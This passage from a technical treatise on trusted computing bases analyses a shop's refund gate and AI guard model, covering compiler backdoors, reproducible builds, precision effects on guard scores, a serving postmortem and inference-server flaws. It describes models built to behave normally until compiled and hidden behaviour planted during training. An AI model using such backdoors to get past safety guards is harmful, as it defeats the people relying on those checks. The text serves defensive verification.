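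A dependency count doesn't measure the quality of the dependencies. Replacing a widely reviewed encryption library with 300 lines of in-house code would lower the count but probably weaken the system.

The width of an interface is the range of inputs a component accepts. The shop's classifier accepts any text a customer can type, but its gate accepts only a record with an action, an order number and an amount, so a tester can cover most kinds of bad record in an afternoon. Narrow interfaces also keep the code behind them short. The AppCore's parser needs only 200 lines because it accepts a small subset of HTML. LARA's checker requires the author to spell out each step of an argument, so it only has to compare statements and needs no software to search for missing steps.

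Counting functions or fields is a poor way to measure how wide an interface is. A database with a single function, "run this command", has a very wide interface if the command can be anything. The shop can instead look for the worst request the component would accept. A tool adapter that takes only approved refund records might accept a duplicate refund, while one that passes any request on to the payment company would accept a request to empty the bank account.

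### Who can change it, and how often

None of these measures covers who can change a component, such as an intern who can edit the refund limit. For each item in the inventory, the shop should list the people and automated accounts that can change it, including anyone who can reset those people's passwords or add members to their group. The number of people who must cooperate to make a change matters more than the total number with access. If any one of nine people can raise the limit, an attacker has nine chances to find someone careless or dishonest, whereas requiring a second person's approval means the attacker needs two such people at once.

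People can also belong to the TCB even if they can't change anything. The AppCore runs under a window manager that shows at the top of the screen whether the program in use is trusted. Users must check that indicator before typing in a card number, so Singaravelu counts them as part of the TCB, although a count of lines of code or accounts would not include them.

Frequent change matters because evidence about a component applies to the version examined. If a team tests its gate in March and changes it in June, the test results apply to the March version. Trustworthy Systems reports that seL4's proof files had grown from 200,000 lines to around 500,000 by 2015, as the developers added features and proved more about the kernel. He and Liu record which revision of their software each measurement came from, and their test counts, removal experiments and timings come from three different revisions.

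The measures can rank the same parts in opposite orders, as in this table of invented figures for the shop:

| Part | Lines of code | Accounts that can change it alone | Changes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 200 | 0 | 4 |
| Refund policy file | 12 | 9 | 50 |
| Tool adapter and its libraries | 20,000 | 3 | 12 |
| Order database software | 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

The database is the largest component by line count, but the policy file is also a concern because nine people can each break the guarantee by changing it. It changes about once a week, and any change could break the guarantee by accident. A low rate of change can also be a risk, since a library that nobody has updated for three years may be missing security fixes.

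### Measuring a guard model

For the promise about harmful text, the inventory also includes a guard model. The program that runs it might have a few thousand lines, but its behavior comes mostly from its weights, which nobody can review the way they would the gate's code. The number of weights is a poor substitute for a line count, since a larger model may well make fewer mistakes.

The shop can measure how often the guard errs. It should report how many examples it used, because small tests give imprecise estimates. Earlier, the shop's classifier caught 18 of 20 manipulative emails, a miss rate of 10%. With only 20 examples, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

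A guard with a perfect test score may also miss some messages in use. If its true miss rate is *p* and the test examples are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%. If a guard catches all 300, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%, but only on messages like those in the test. The result applies to one combination of weights, threshold and surrounding software, so the shop should repeat the test when it changes any of them.

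Provenance is the record of who trained the weights, on what data, and how the file reached the operator. A digest lets the operator confirm that the file it loads is the one it tested, but it can't show that the tested file was any good or that nobody planted a hidden behavior during training.

The shop also needs to know who can replace the weights. If it runs the guard itself, anyone who can write to the folder that holds them can do so. If it rents the guard as an online service, the provider's staff can replace the model, perhaps without telling anyone, and the shop may have no file from which to compute a digest.

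### The chance that every part holds

Reliability engineers say that parts are in series when the failure of any one breaks the whole. The parts of a TCB are in series by definition. If part *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of failing during a year in a way that breaks the guarantee, and the failures are independent, the chance that the guarantee survives the year is

*P* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

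Suppose the refund limit depends on the gate and five other parts: the refund policy, the order database, the tool adapter, the payment credentials and the operating system. Suppose also that the gate has a 1% chance of failure and each of the others has a 2% chance. Then *P* = 0.99 × 0.98⁵, or about 89.5%. A perfect gate would raise *P* only to 90.4%. The shop would gain as much by cutting the risk of any one of the other five parts from 2% to 1%, and doing that for all five would raise *P* to 94.1%.

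These percentages are invented, and the shop would struggle to find real ones. He and Liu's checker agreed with a reference version on all 673 inputs that called for a verdict and on all 66 malformed inputs. This is good evidence that the checker works, but the inputs were selected test cases, not a random sample of what an attacker might send, so the result doesn't convert into a yearly probability of failure. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to work on next month than for telling customers how safe they are.

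Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the parts fail independently, which isn't true when failures share a cause. One administrator account might control the policy file, the database and the credentials, or the gate and the adapter might use the same faulty library. If the individual percentages already include these shared causes, failures tend to happen together, and the chance that nothing fails is higher than the product. If every failure coincided with a failure of the riskiest part, *P* would be 98%.

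People tend to estimate each part separately and leave the shared cause out of every estimate, which makes the result too optimistic. Listing the shared cause as a separate item in the inventory corrects this. If the shop estimates a 3% chance that the administrator account will be stolen in a year, the 89.5% falls to 86.8%, and protecting that account becomes more valuable than perfecting the gate.

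## Compilers and build tools

A reviewer can read all 200 lines of the shop's gate, but the shop installs and runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from those lines. If the compiler translates them incorrectly, the program that decides on refunds will differ from the one the reviewer approved. This can happen because somebody tampered with the compiler or because its developers made a mistake.

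### A compiler that hides its own changes

In the Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed in three stages how far tampering can go.

The first stage is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can include any amount of extra code, which it also prints.

The second stage depends on developers writing the C compiler in C. Suppose they want the compiler to accept \v for the vertical tab, character 11. The existing compiler rejects \v, so they write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. The new compiler translates \v to 11, so they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one before.

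In the third stage, Thompson used this inheritance for an attack. He added code to the compiler that checked whether it was compiling the Unix login program and, if so, made the program accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code that inserted both pieces whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself, using the self-copying trick from the first stage. After compiling and installing this version once, he could delete both pieces from the source. The source of the compiler and of the login program then looked clean, but each new compiler still contained the attack.

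A compiler could remove the ownership check from the shop's gate in the same way. Recompiling the compiler from clean source wouldn't help, because the old compiler does the recompiling. Thompson noted that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could do the same, and that the attack gets harder to detect at lower levels.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea of the trusting trust attack to a 1974 Air Force evaluation by Karger and Schell. It also reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, cites online discussions for a conflicting account that a colleague noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. This is weak evidence, but it illustrates that hidden code can also have bugs.

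### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, checks a suspect compiler by compiling its source twice. Compiling the source only once with a second compiler and comparing the result with the suspect executable doesn't work, because two uncompromised compilers usually produce different machine instructions for the same source.

Suppose the shop suspects compiler *A*, which supposedly compiled itself from source *S*. The shop also has compiler *T*, from unrelated developers. Write c(*S*, *X*) for the executable that compiler *X* produces from *S*. The shop then takes four steps:

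1. Compile *S* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it isn't, something uncontrolled, such as a timestamp, is affecting the output, and the shop has to fix that first. A tampered compiler can also pass this step.
2. Compile *S* with *T* to get *A*₁ = c(*S*, *T*). Its instructions differ from *A*'s, but it should behave as *S* specifies.
3. Compile *S* with *A*₁ to get *A*₂ = c(*S*, *A*₁).
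4. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has no hidden code, *A* and *A*₁ are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input. So c(*S*, *A*₁) = c(*S*, *A*) = *A*, and the files match. If *A* contains hidden code that isn't in *S*, *A*₂ will lack it, because *A* wasn't used in steps 2 and 3.

The argument assumes that *T* gives every construct in *S* the meaning that *S* requires, including any nonstandard language extensions. It also assumes that the compiler *S* describes is deterministic and that the shop holds its options and libraries constant. Finally, *T*, the comparison program and the machines they run on must contain nothing that would affect these particular compilations. *T* could contain malicious code aimed at some other program without spoiling the result, so an attacker has to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

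A match shows only that *A* corresponds to *S*, so somebody still has to read *S*. It also doesn't cover later releases. An attacker could put malicious code into the source of one release and delete it from the next, while the copy in the compiled binary keeps reproducing itself. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating the check for every release.

Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) gave the first public demonstration of the method, using the large GNU compiler, GCC, to check tcc, a small C compiler. The 2009 work extended the method to GCC itself and to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it detected the corruption.

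A second approach, bootstrapping from a small seed, avoids relying on an existing compiler. The builder starts with perhaps a few hundred bytes of machine code, few enough for a person to check each one. This seed builds a simple assembler, which builds a minimal compiler, which builds a larger one, and so on until a modern compiler is built. Every stage after the seed has readable source, so no old executable can pass on hidden code. But somebody must read the source of every stage, and the seed still relies on the processor and any operating system under it.

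### Reproducible builds

Attackers can also alter a program without touching the compiler, by tampering with other steps between the source and the installed file, such as linking and packaging. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file, so independent parties can rebuild the program and compare results. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers injected malicious code during the build, as the kind of tampering this could expose.

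Reproducible builds don't defeat Thompson's attack by themselves, because everyone who rebuilds with the same tampered compiler gets the same bad file. Diverse double-compiling or bootstrapping from a small seed is also needed to establish that the compiler is sound.

Reproducible builds are now normal in at least one large Linux distribution, Debian. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would keep new packages out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, if they could not be reproduced, and would also block existing packages that stopped being reproducible. Debian's service repeats each build from a record of the original, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, reported that 23,371 processor-independent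 packages passed and 414 failed, a 98.3% success rate. Gevers (2026), in *Re*, a follow-up from the release team, said there would be exceptions.

The registries from which programmers download libraries are far behind. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) attempted to rebuild samples of packages from four of them. For PyPI, the main Python registry, the rebuild finished for 49.1% of the packages, and 64.6% of those matched the published version by the study's standards. That is about 32% of the sample, compared with about 65% for Crates.io, the Rust registry. A package that fails may not have been tampered with, since the most common reason for failure was that the researchers couldn't determine which version of the source the package came from.

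Cannon proposes that Python packages record their source and the tools that built them, which could happen without extra work for package authors. Recording the source alone may not help much. Among PyPI packages that already had a source record, using it raised the verified share by only 3.6 percentage points. These packages were verified more often than others mostly because the projects that publish source records follow more careful practices.

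### Honest mistakes in compilers

A compiler free of malicious code can still produce a wrong program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool built to measure how often this happens. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. A test script compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers the majority usually shows which.

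This works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, for which it may choose among several results. Csmith analyzes each program while generating it and adds run-time checks so that the checksum never depends on either kind of behavior.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release.

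One of these bugs was in a version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux. It miscompiled a function that checked whether 1 was greater than 255, with the two numbers stored in different types, so the function returned true. The shop's gate relies on the same kind of comparison when it checks a refund against the price. The bug came from Ubuntu's modified copy of GCC and wasn't in the standard release.

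Turning off optimization, a common precaution, reduces the risk of miscompilation but doesn't eliminate it. With optimization disabled, Csmith still found two bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM that produced wrong code.

In a separate test of a million random programs, the then-newest GCC gave wrong results for about 0.005% of them and the then-newest LLVM for about 0.0002%. These figures are about 15 years old, and both teams had already fixed many bugs that Csmith found. Random programs combine language features in unusual ways, so an ordinary 200-line gate is probably less likely to trigger a bug.

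A correct compiler can remove a safety check too. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, a system for confining untrusted programs. After a routine rewrite, the code shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so the compiler was still correct when it turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing. The mistake was in the source code, but a reviewer who assumed the check did what it appeared to do would have missed it.

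### What a verified compiler proves

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof shows that if CompCert successfully compiles a program that never runs into undefined behavior, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behavior as the source.

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. They found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the part that reads C source, which the proof didn't yet cover. In two other cases, CompCert generated a number too large for its field in a PowerPC instruction because its formal description of the processor left out the limit. The assembler rejected that code. They found no errors in the optimization stages, where the other compilers had many.

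Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what a user still has to trust and the faults that developers found there later:

| Stage | Does the proof cover it? | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reading C source | Partly | The size of the wrong variable, when two shared a name |
| Optimizing and translating to an internal form of assembly | Yes | None that Csmith detected |
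| Expanding shortcuts and printing the assembly text | No | Wrong memory-copy code on four processor types; arguments in the wrong order |
| Assembling and linking | No; another toolchain does this | Outside CompCert |

CompCert's proof also depends on accurate formal descriptions of C and of the processor. Coq (now Rocq), the program that checks the proof, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger a bug that both hid a bad optimization and escaped testing. They worry more about the unproved code at either end of the compiler. The OCaml compiler is also in the TCB, because Coq translates CompCert into OCaml so that it can run.

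CompCert is useful where mistakes could have severe consequences. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in control software for nuclear plants, whose developers strictly avoid the extensions that the proof doesn't cover. The seL4 team chose instead to compile the kernel with GCC and then prove that the output matches the source, a technique called translation validation. Heiser, the kernel's lead designer, preferred this approach. He argued that CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's and might assume a slightly different meaning of C.

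### Tampering or mistakes

The best-known case of tampering is XcodeGhost, from 2015. Attackers added a malicious file to installers for Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone apps, and uploaded them to a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who used these copies built infected apps from clean source code. The apps sent information about users' devices to the attackers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, called XcodeGhost the first compiler malware for Apple's desktop operating system.

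eWeek's *XcodeGhost Malware Takes Aim at Apple App Store* counted at least 39 affected apps, including WeChat, which had about 500 million users. Two other groups reported 344 and 3,418 infected apps, figures that Palo Alto Networks repeated but did not verify. XcodeGhost was simpler than Thompson's attack because it didn't need to survive a rebuild of the compiler. Developers could have avoided it by downloading Xcode from Apple.

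Wheeler describes an earlier case, the Win32.Induc virus of 2009. It modified installed copies of the compiler for the Delphi programming language. Every program that an infected compiler built was infected too.

That makes two well-documented cases of subverted compilers in ordinary use, compared with 325 bugs from a single study of compilers nobody had tampered with. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Many of the 325 bugs crashed the compiler, which then produced no executable that could cause a bad refund. Accidental bugs are also easier to find because nobody is hiding them, and some subverted compilers may remain undiscovered. One subverted compiler can also do far more damage than one bug, as XcodeGhost did by reaching hundreds of millions of people.

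Even so, the shop is more likely to encounter an accidental compiler bug than tampering, and ordinary testing is good at catching such bugs. If the compiler mistranslates the comparison between refund and price, a test with refunds at the price and one cent above it will probably reveal the error. The shop has to test the executable it will install, because a debug version built with different options may not contain the error. Testing is much worse at catching tampering. For example, Thompson's login program behaved normally for everyone who didn't type the secret password.

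### Building the refund gate

A reproducible build of the gate should take little work to set up, probably days for a few hundred lines. The shop has to fix the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, remove timestamps and other varying data from the output, and have a second person rebuild the gate on a separate machine. Whole distributions need far more work. Bernhard M. (2026) reports in *What happened with reproducible builds* spending a significant share of two years on reproducibility for two versions of SUSE Linux.

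A reproducible build also needs upkeep, which is easier to overlook. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) revisited 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 15,831 (83.7%) still built; the rest failed because the tools and services they relied on had changed. So the shop should archive its compiler and libraries along with the source.

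If the two builds match, an attacker who controls only one build machine can't have altered the gate unnoticed. The source could still be incorrect, and the shared compiler could still be compromised. The shop can reasonably rely on others to check the compiler. Wheeler expected few users to do diverse double-compiling themselves, and suggested that trusted organizations do it and publish digests of the compilers they have checked.

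The shop might instead write the gate in Python, an interpreted language, and install the source itself. A reviewer could then compare the file on the server with the approved one. But the interpreter that runs the source would join the TCB, along with its standard library. The C compiler would stay in the TCB, because the usual Python interpreter is written in C. Wheeler likewise notes that using an interpreted language only moves Thompson's attack to another place. Python also saves a translated copy of each module it imports and normally reuses that copy until the source changes, so anyone who can write to the saved copies can change what runs.

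Libraries from PyPI would add more to the trusted computing base. Cannon warns that even a package written entirely in Python passes through a build tool that could insert malicious code.

For most teams, Python is still a reasonable choice if the gate imports nothing beyond the standard library and the interpreter comes from a distribution that checks its builds. Python's integers grow as needed, so a large refund total can't overflow, whereas signed integer overflow in C is undefined behavior. A team that mostly writes Python is also less likely to make a mistake in it than in C. The interpreter has many more lines of code than the gate, but many other people run and test it every day. The classifier brings in machine-learning compilers, but the refund limit doesn't depend on them.

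## Machine-learning compilers, arithmetic and serving software

The promise about harmful replies depends on machine-learning compilers because a guard model enforces it. Compilers and serving software determine which calculations the guard performs, in what order and at what numerical precision, so its score can change even when its weights stay the same.

### From weights to a score

Developers describe a guard model as a graph of operations, mostly multiplications and additions on large tables of numbers. A machine-learning compiler rewrites the graph for a particular processor. It often fuses operations, merging several into one so that the processor doesn't have to store and reload the results in between. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The original model multiplies its input by 0.1, adds 0.3, subtracts 0.1 and divides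 by the square root of 1. The compiled model multiplies by 0.1 and adds 0.2. The two are mathematically identical, but a computer rounds after each step, so the compiled version, which has fewer steps, can give a different result.

The operations run as kernels, small programs for a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Serving software called an inference server, such as the open-source vLLM, runs these kernels on batches of requests. *Vosti* (2026), a design for repeatable inference, lists what a server may vary between requests, including which other requests share the batch, how it divides a long prompt and what it reuses from memory. These choices should affect only speed, but they can also change results because a kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch has a different shape.

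The order of additions matters because number formats have limited precision. The 32-bit format fp32 uses 23 bits for the fractional part of a number, while bf16, a 16-bit format common for running models, uses 7. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even numbers. A program that starts with 256 and adds 1 twice, rounding each time, gets 256, but one that adds the two 1s first gets 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real errors are smaller, but they accumulate over many layers.

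### A score near 0.5

Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring bf16 values are 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) apart, so the next value above 0.5 is about 0.5039. Just below 0.5, the spacing is half as large, so the next value down is about 0.4980.

Suppose the shop's classifier blocks any email that scores at least 0.5, and exact arithmetic would give one email a score of 0.4995. If the software stores the score in bf16, it rounds to 0.5 and the classifier blocks the email. Rounding can also let an email through. If the threshold is 0.501, the classifier should block an email with an exact score of 0.5015, but bf16 rounds the score to 0.5 and the email passes.

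The shop can prevent this by calculating the final score in fp32. Rounding earlier in the model is harder to avoid and can have a larger effect. Many guard models are language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word, and *z* is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. Between 16 and 32, bf16 values are 0.125 apart. Suppose the exact logits are 20.07 for "unsafe" and 20.05 for "safe". Then *z* is 0.02, the score is 0.505, and the guard blocks the message. If small errors in earlier layers swap the two logits, bf16 rounds "unsafe" to 20 and "safe" to 20.125. The score falls to 0.469, and the guard allows the message.

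The same error changes the score much less when the guard is confident. A small change in *z* changes the score by about *s*(1 − *s*) times as much, so an error of 0.1 moves a score of 0.5 by 0.025 but a score of 0.99 by only 0.001. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* when they ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other requests, using four models and four types of chip. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. Larger batches increased the variation.

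### Compiling ordinary models

Chen and colleagues tested whether compiling a model changes its decisions, using three compilers and 100 random test images per model. Compilation always changed the numerical outputs, by less than a millionth, but never changed a predicted label.

They then compiled 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and searched for inputs on which a model's top two labels nearly tied. For 31 of the models, they found inputs that the original and compiled versions labeled differently. They also showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally until someone compiles it.

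The researchers constructed the inputs to cause errors, so the figure of 31 in 100 doesn't mean that compilation often causes them in ordinary use. These errors are probably of little use to attackers either, because someone who can bring a message that close to the threshold can usually push it across. The deliberately built model is the greater danger for an organization that downloads its guard, because tests on the uncompiled version would miss the hidden behavior.

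### Restarts, batches and fewer bits

To save memory and money, operators often quantize a model, storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compares this deliberate change with changes that operators might not notice. It uses two decision models, which, like guards, choose from a fixed set of answers. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed.

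| Change | Model with 9 billion weights | Model with 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, bf16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restarting vLLM, bf16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restarting vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Changing the batch size from 1 to 8, bf16 | 8 | 15 |
| Quantizing to 8 bits in vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantizing to 4 bits in vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

The llama.cpp server processed one request at a time, which may explain why its results never changed. For vLLM, a single restart can give a misleading estimate of how much results vary. Three instances of the larger model's 4-bit version were started with identical settings, and the three pairs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

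A classifier's score can change a lot without changing its label. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and varied how the software ran them. In fp32, changing the batch shape never changed a label. In bf16, it moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability from one class to another, though labels changed mainly where the top classes nearly tied. Such shifts matter for a guard that blocks messages when the "harmful" score passes a threshold of 0.2. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the guard now blocks the message even though "harmless" is still the more likely label.

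Kasa and colleagues found the largest effect in padding, the filler tokens that make every text in a batch the same length. In two families of classifiers, filler on the left changed the position numbers of the real tokens, and the label changed in about one comparison in five. Numbering only the real tokens solved the problem.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether batching changes small language models' refusals of harmful requests. Automated scoring suggested a change in 0.51% of safety cases. A person reviewed 63 apparent changes and judged 17 to be real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. On 55 prompts already suspected of being unstable, batching changed 22 results in standard vLLM and none with batch-invariant kernels, which give each request the same result whatever else is in the batch. These models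 write answers instead of classifying text, so the rate is only a rough guide for a dedicated guard.

Batch-invariant kernels can be slow. In one *LLM-42* (2026) test, a single request that needed a repeatable result cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. The slowdown has since shrunk. *CoRun* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch instead, and had 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (2026) reports batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed. A shop with a small guard and short emails may well find repeatable inference fast enough.

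Quantization is the larger concern, and accuracy figures can hide its effects. Over 31,275 questions, one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit versions got 436 wrong that the original had right and 430 right that the original had wrong, a net loss of only six. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found the same effect in reward models, which score other models' answers. Quantizing them to 4 bits changed between 1.1% and 12.3% of their decisions, with the smallest model affected most. In one case 119 of 2,985 decisions changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, so accuracy moved by only 0.03 percentage points.

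This kind of cancellation can hide a loss of security in a guard. If quantization makes the guard miss 60 more harmful messages and correctly allow 60 more harmless ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but an adversary can exploit the 60 additional misses.

The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much a model's decisions will change. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed a small decision model in several ways. Converting it from fp32 to bf16 changed 0.2% of decisions on data like its training data but 2.2% on unfamiliar questions. A standard 8-bit conversion for ordinary processors changed 30%, almost entirely because of one layer. Keeping that layer in fp32 reduced this to 2.9%.

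There is less evidence on real guard models. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a 4-bit guard that outscored a 16-bit version seven times its size on the developers' English test. This is good evidence that a quantized guard can work, but the overall scores don't show how many individual decisions differed between the two versions.

Quantization can make a model unusable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that one quantization method left a chat model producing invalid output 99.8% of the time, while four others kept its rate of safe answers within one percentage point of the original. If a guard model broke this way and the surrounding code failed open, nearly every message would pass.

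### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in the software that serves its Claude models. The faults overlapped in August and early September, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause.

The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

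On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

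The remaining fault involved XLA, the compiler that prepares models for TPUs. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the most probable ones. The model is spread over many chips, so the software has to combine and sort probabilities from all of them. The trouble developed over several months:

1. Claude calculated the probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. By default, XLA could convert some operations to fp32 to save time.
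2. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were therefore working at different precisions. Suppose one finds that the highest probability is 0.4012, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second has rounded the same token's probability to 0.4004 in bf16, it discards the token.
3. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose it. Engineers added a workaround.
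4. In late August 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision mismatch. They believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround.
5. That exposed a different fault. The code used a fast, approximate method called top-k to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this by accident.

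The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k method and moved more of the calculation to fp32.

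Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, and trying changes on small groups first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal a small decline, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and it planned to run quality checks continuously on production systems.

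All three faults affected models that answer users. The postmortem doesn't report any effect on guard models, so applying its findings to them is an inference, though a reasonable one if the guard uses similar servers and compilers. A guard that gives a one-word verdict may be more vulnerable than a chatbot, because it writes no further text that could correct a wrong word. If the software drops "unsafe" when it is the most probable token, the next candidate is probably "safe". A guard that reads its score directly from the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" would avoid the top-k fault, but a routing error could still send its requests to a badly configured server.

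### Security flaws in inference servers

An attacker who controls the inference server can make the guard return any score, so the server is part of the TCB for the promise about harmful text. Recent vLLM advisories describe three main types of flaw.

The first is unsafe loading of code that comes with a model, whose files can include programs as well as weights. *CVE-2026-27893*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that vLLM from version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0 could run such code for some models even if the operator had explicitly forbidden it. *PYSEC-2026-2010*, in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes code that could run while vLLM was starting, before any request arrived. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records that versions before 0.22.0 relied on an assertion to stop malicious model code. Assertions are debugging checks that Python can be set to skip,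 so they are a poor way to enforce security.

Unsafe deserialization is a flaw in how a program turns received data back into internal objects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* warns that anyone with access to the affected vLLM interface could crash the server and might be able to run code on it. The third type is a fault in handling media. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an image-processing flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could give an attacker control of the server when combined with another flaw.

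The shop can reduce its exposure by disabling image input on a guard that reads only text and by letting only its own software contact the server. It should also compute a digest of the whole model folder, since a digest of the weights alone wouldn't reveal added code. It still has to install security updates promptly, and an update can bring new kernels that change the guard's scores.

### Comparing production with a reference

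The shop needs to know whether the guard in production makes the same decisions as the guard it evaluated. It can test this by running the same messages through the production system and a reference implementation, then comparing the results message by message.

The reference system should be as simple as possible, since its speed doesn't matter. It uses the original, unquantized weights in fp32, without compiler optimizations, and processes one message at a time. Both systems should receive the same tokens, or a truncated message could look like an arithmetic error. The production side should use the same chips, server version, compiled model and settings used for customers' messages. The shop should run each message through it both singly and in batches of several sizes, because the top-k fault appeared only at certain batch sizes.

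Testers should also restart the production server several times and compare its outputs across restarts. Blagojevich and Sunderland recommend this so that testers don't attribute ordinary variation between restarts to quantization.

The messages near the threshold are the most sensitive to small arithmetic changes. To find them, the shop can score a large collection of past emails with the reference and record each email's margin *m*, the distance between its *z* and the value of *z* at the threshold. That value is ln(*t* / (1 − *t*)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5 and about −1.39 for 0.2. Next, it runs a few hundred of the emails through production and calculates σ, the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems' values of *z*. If the differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, the chance that an email's decision changes is

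*P*(change) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that a decision changes is 50% at the threshold, 16% one σ away and about 2% two σ away. Shewale and colleagues used this formula for quantized reward models and found that 89% to 100% of changed decisions had margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the overall rate of changed decisions in all 30 of their reward-model tests but underestimated it in two of six tests on language models used as judges, so it is a rough guide for the shop.

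If σ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the band within 2σ of the threshold covers reference scores from about 0.45 to 0.55. If 60 of 10,000 past emails fall in that band, spread evenly across it, about 12 of their decisions should change. A random sample of 1,000 emails would contain only about one such change and could easily contain none. If too few real emails fall in the band, staff can reword others until their reference scores do. They should report those results separately, since edited emails don't show how often ordinary traffic is affected.

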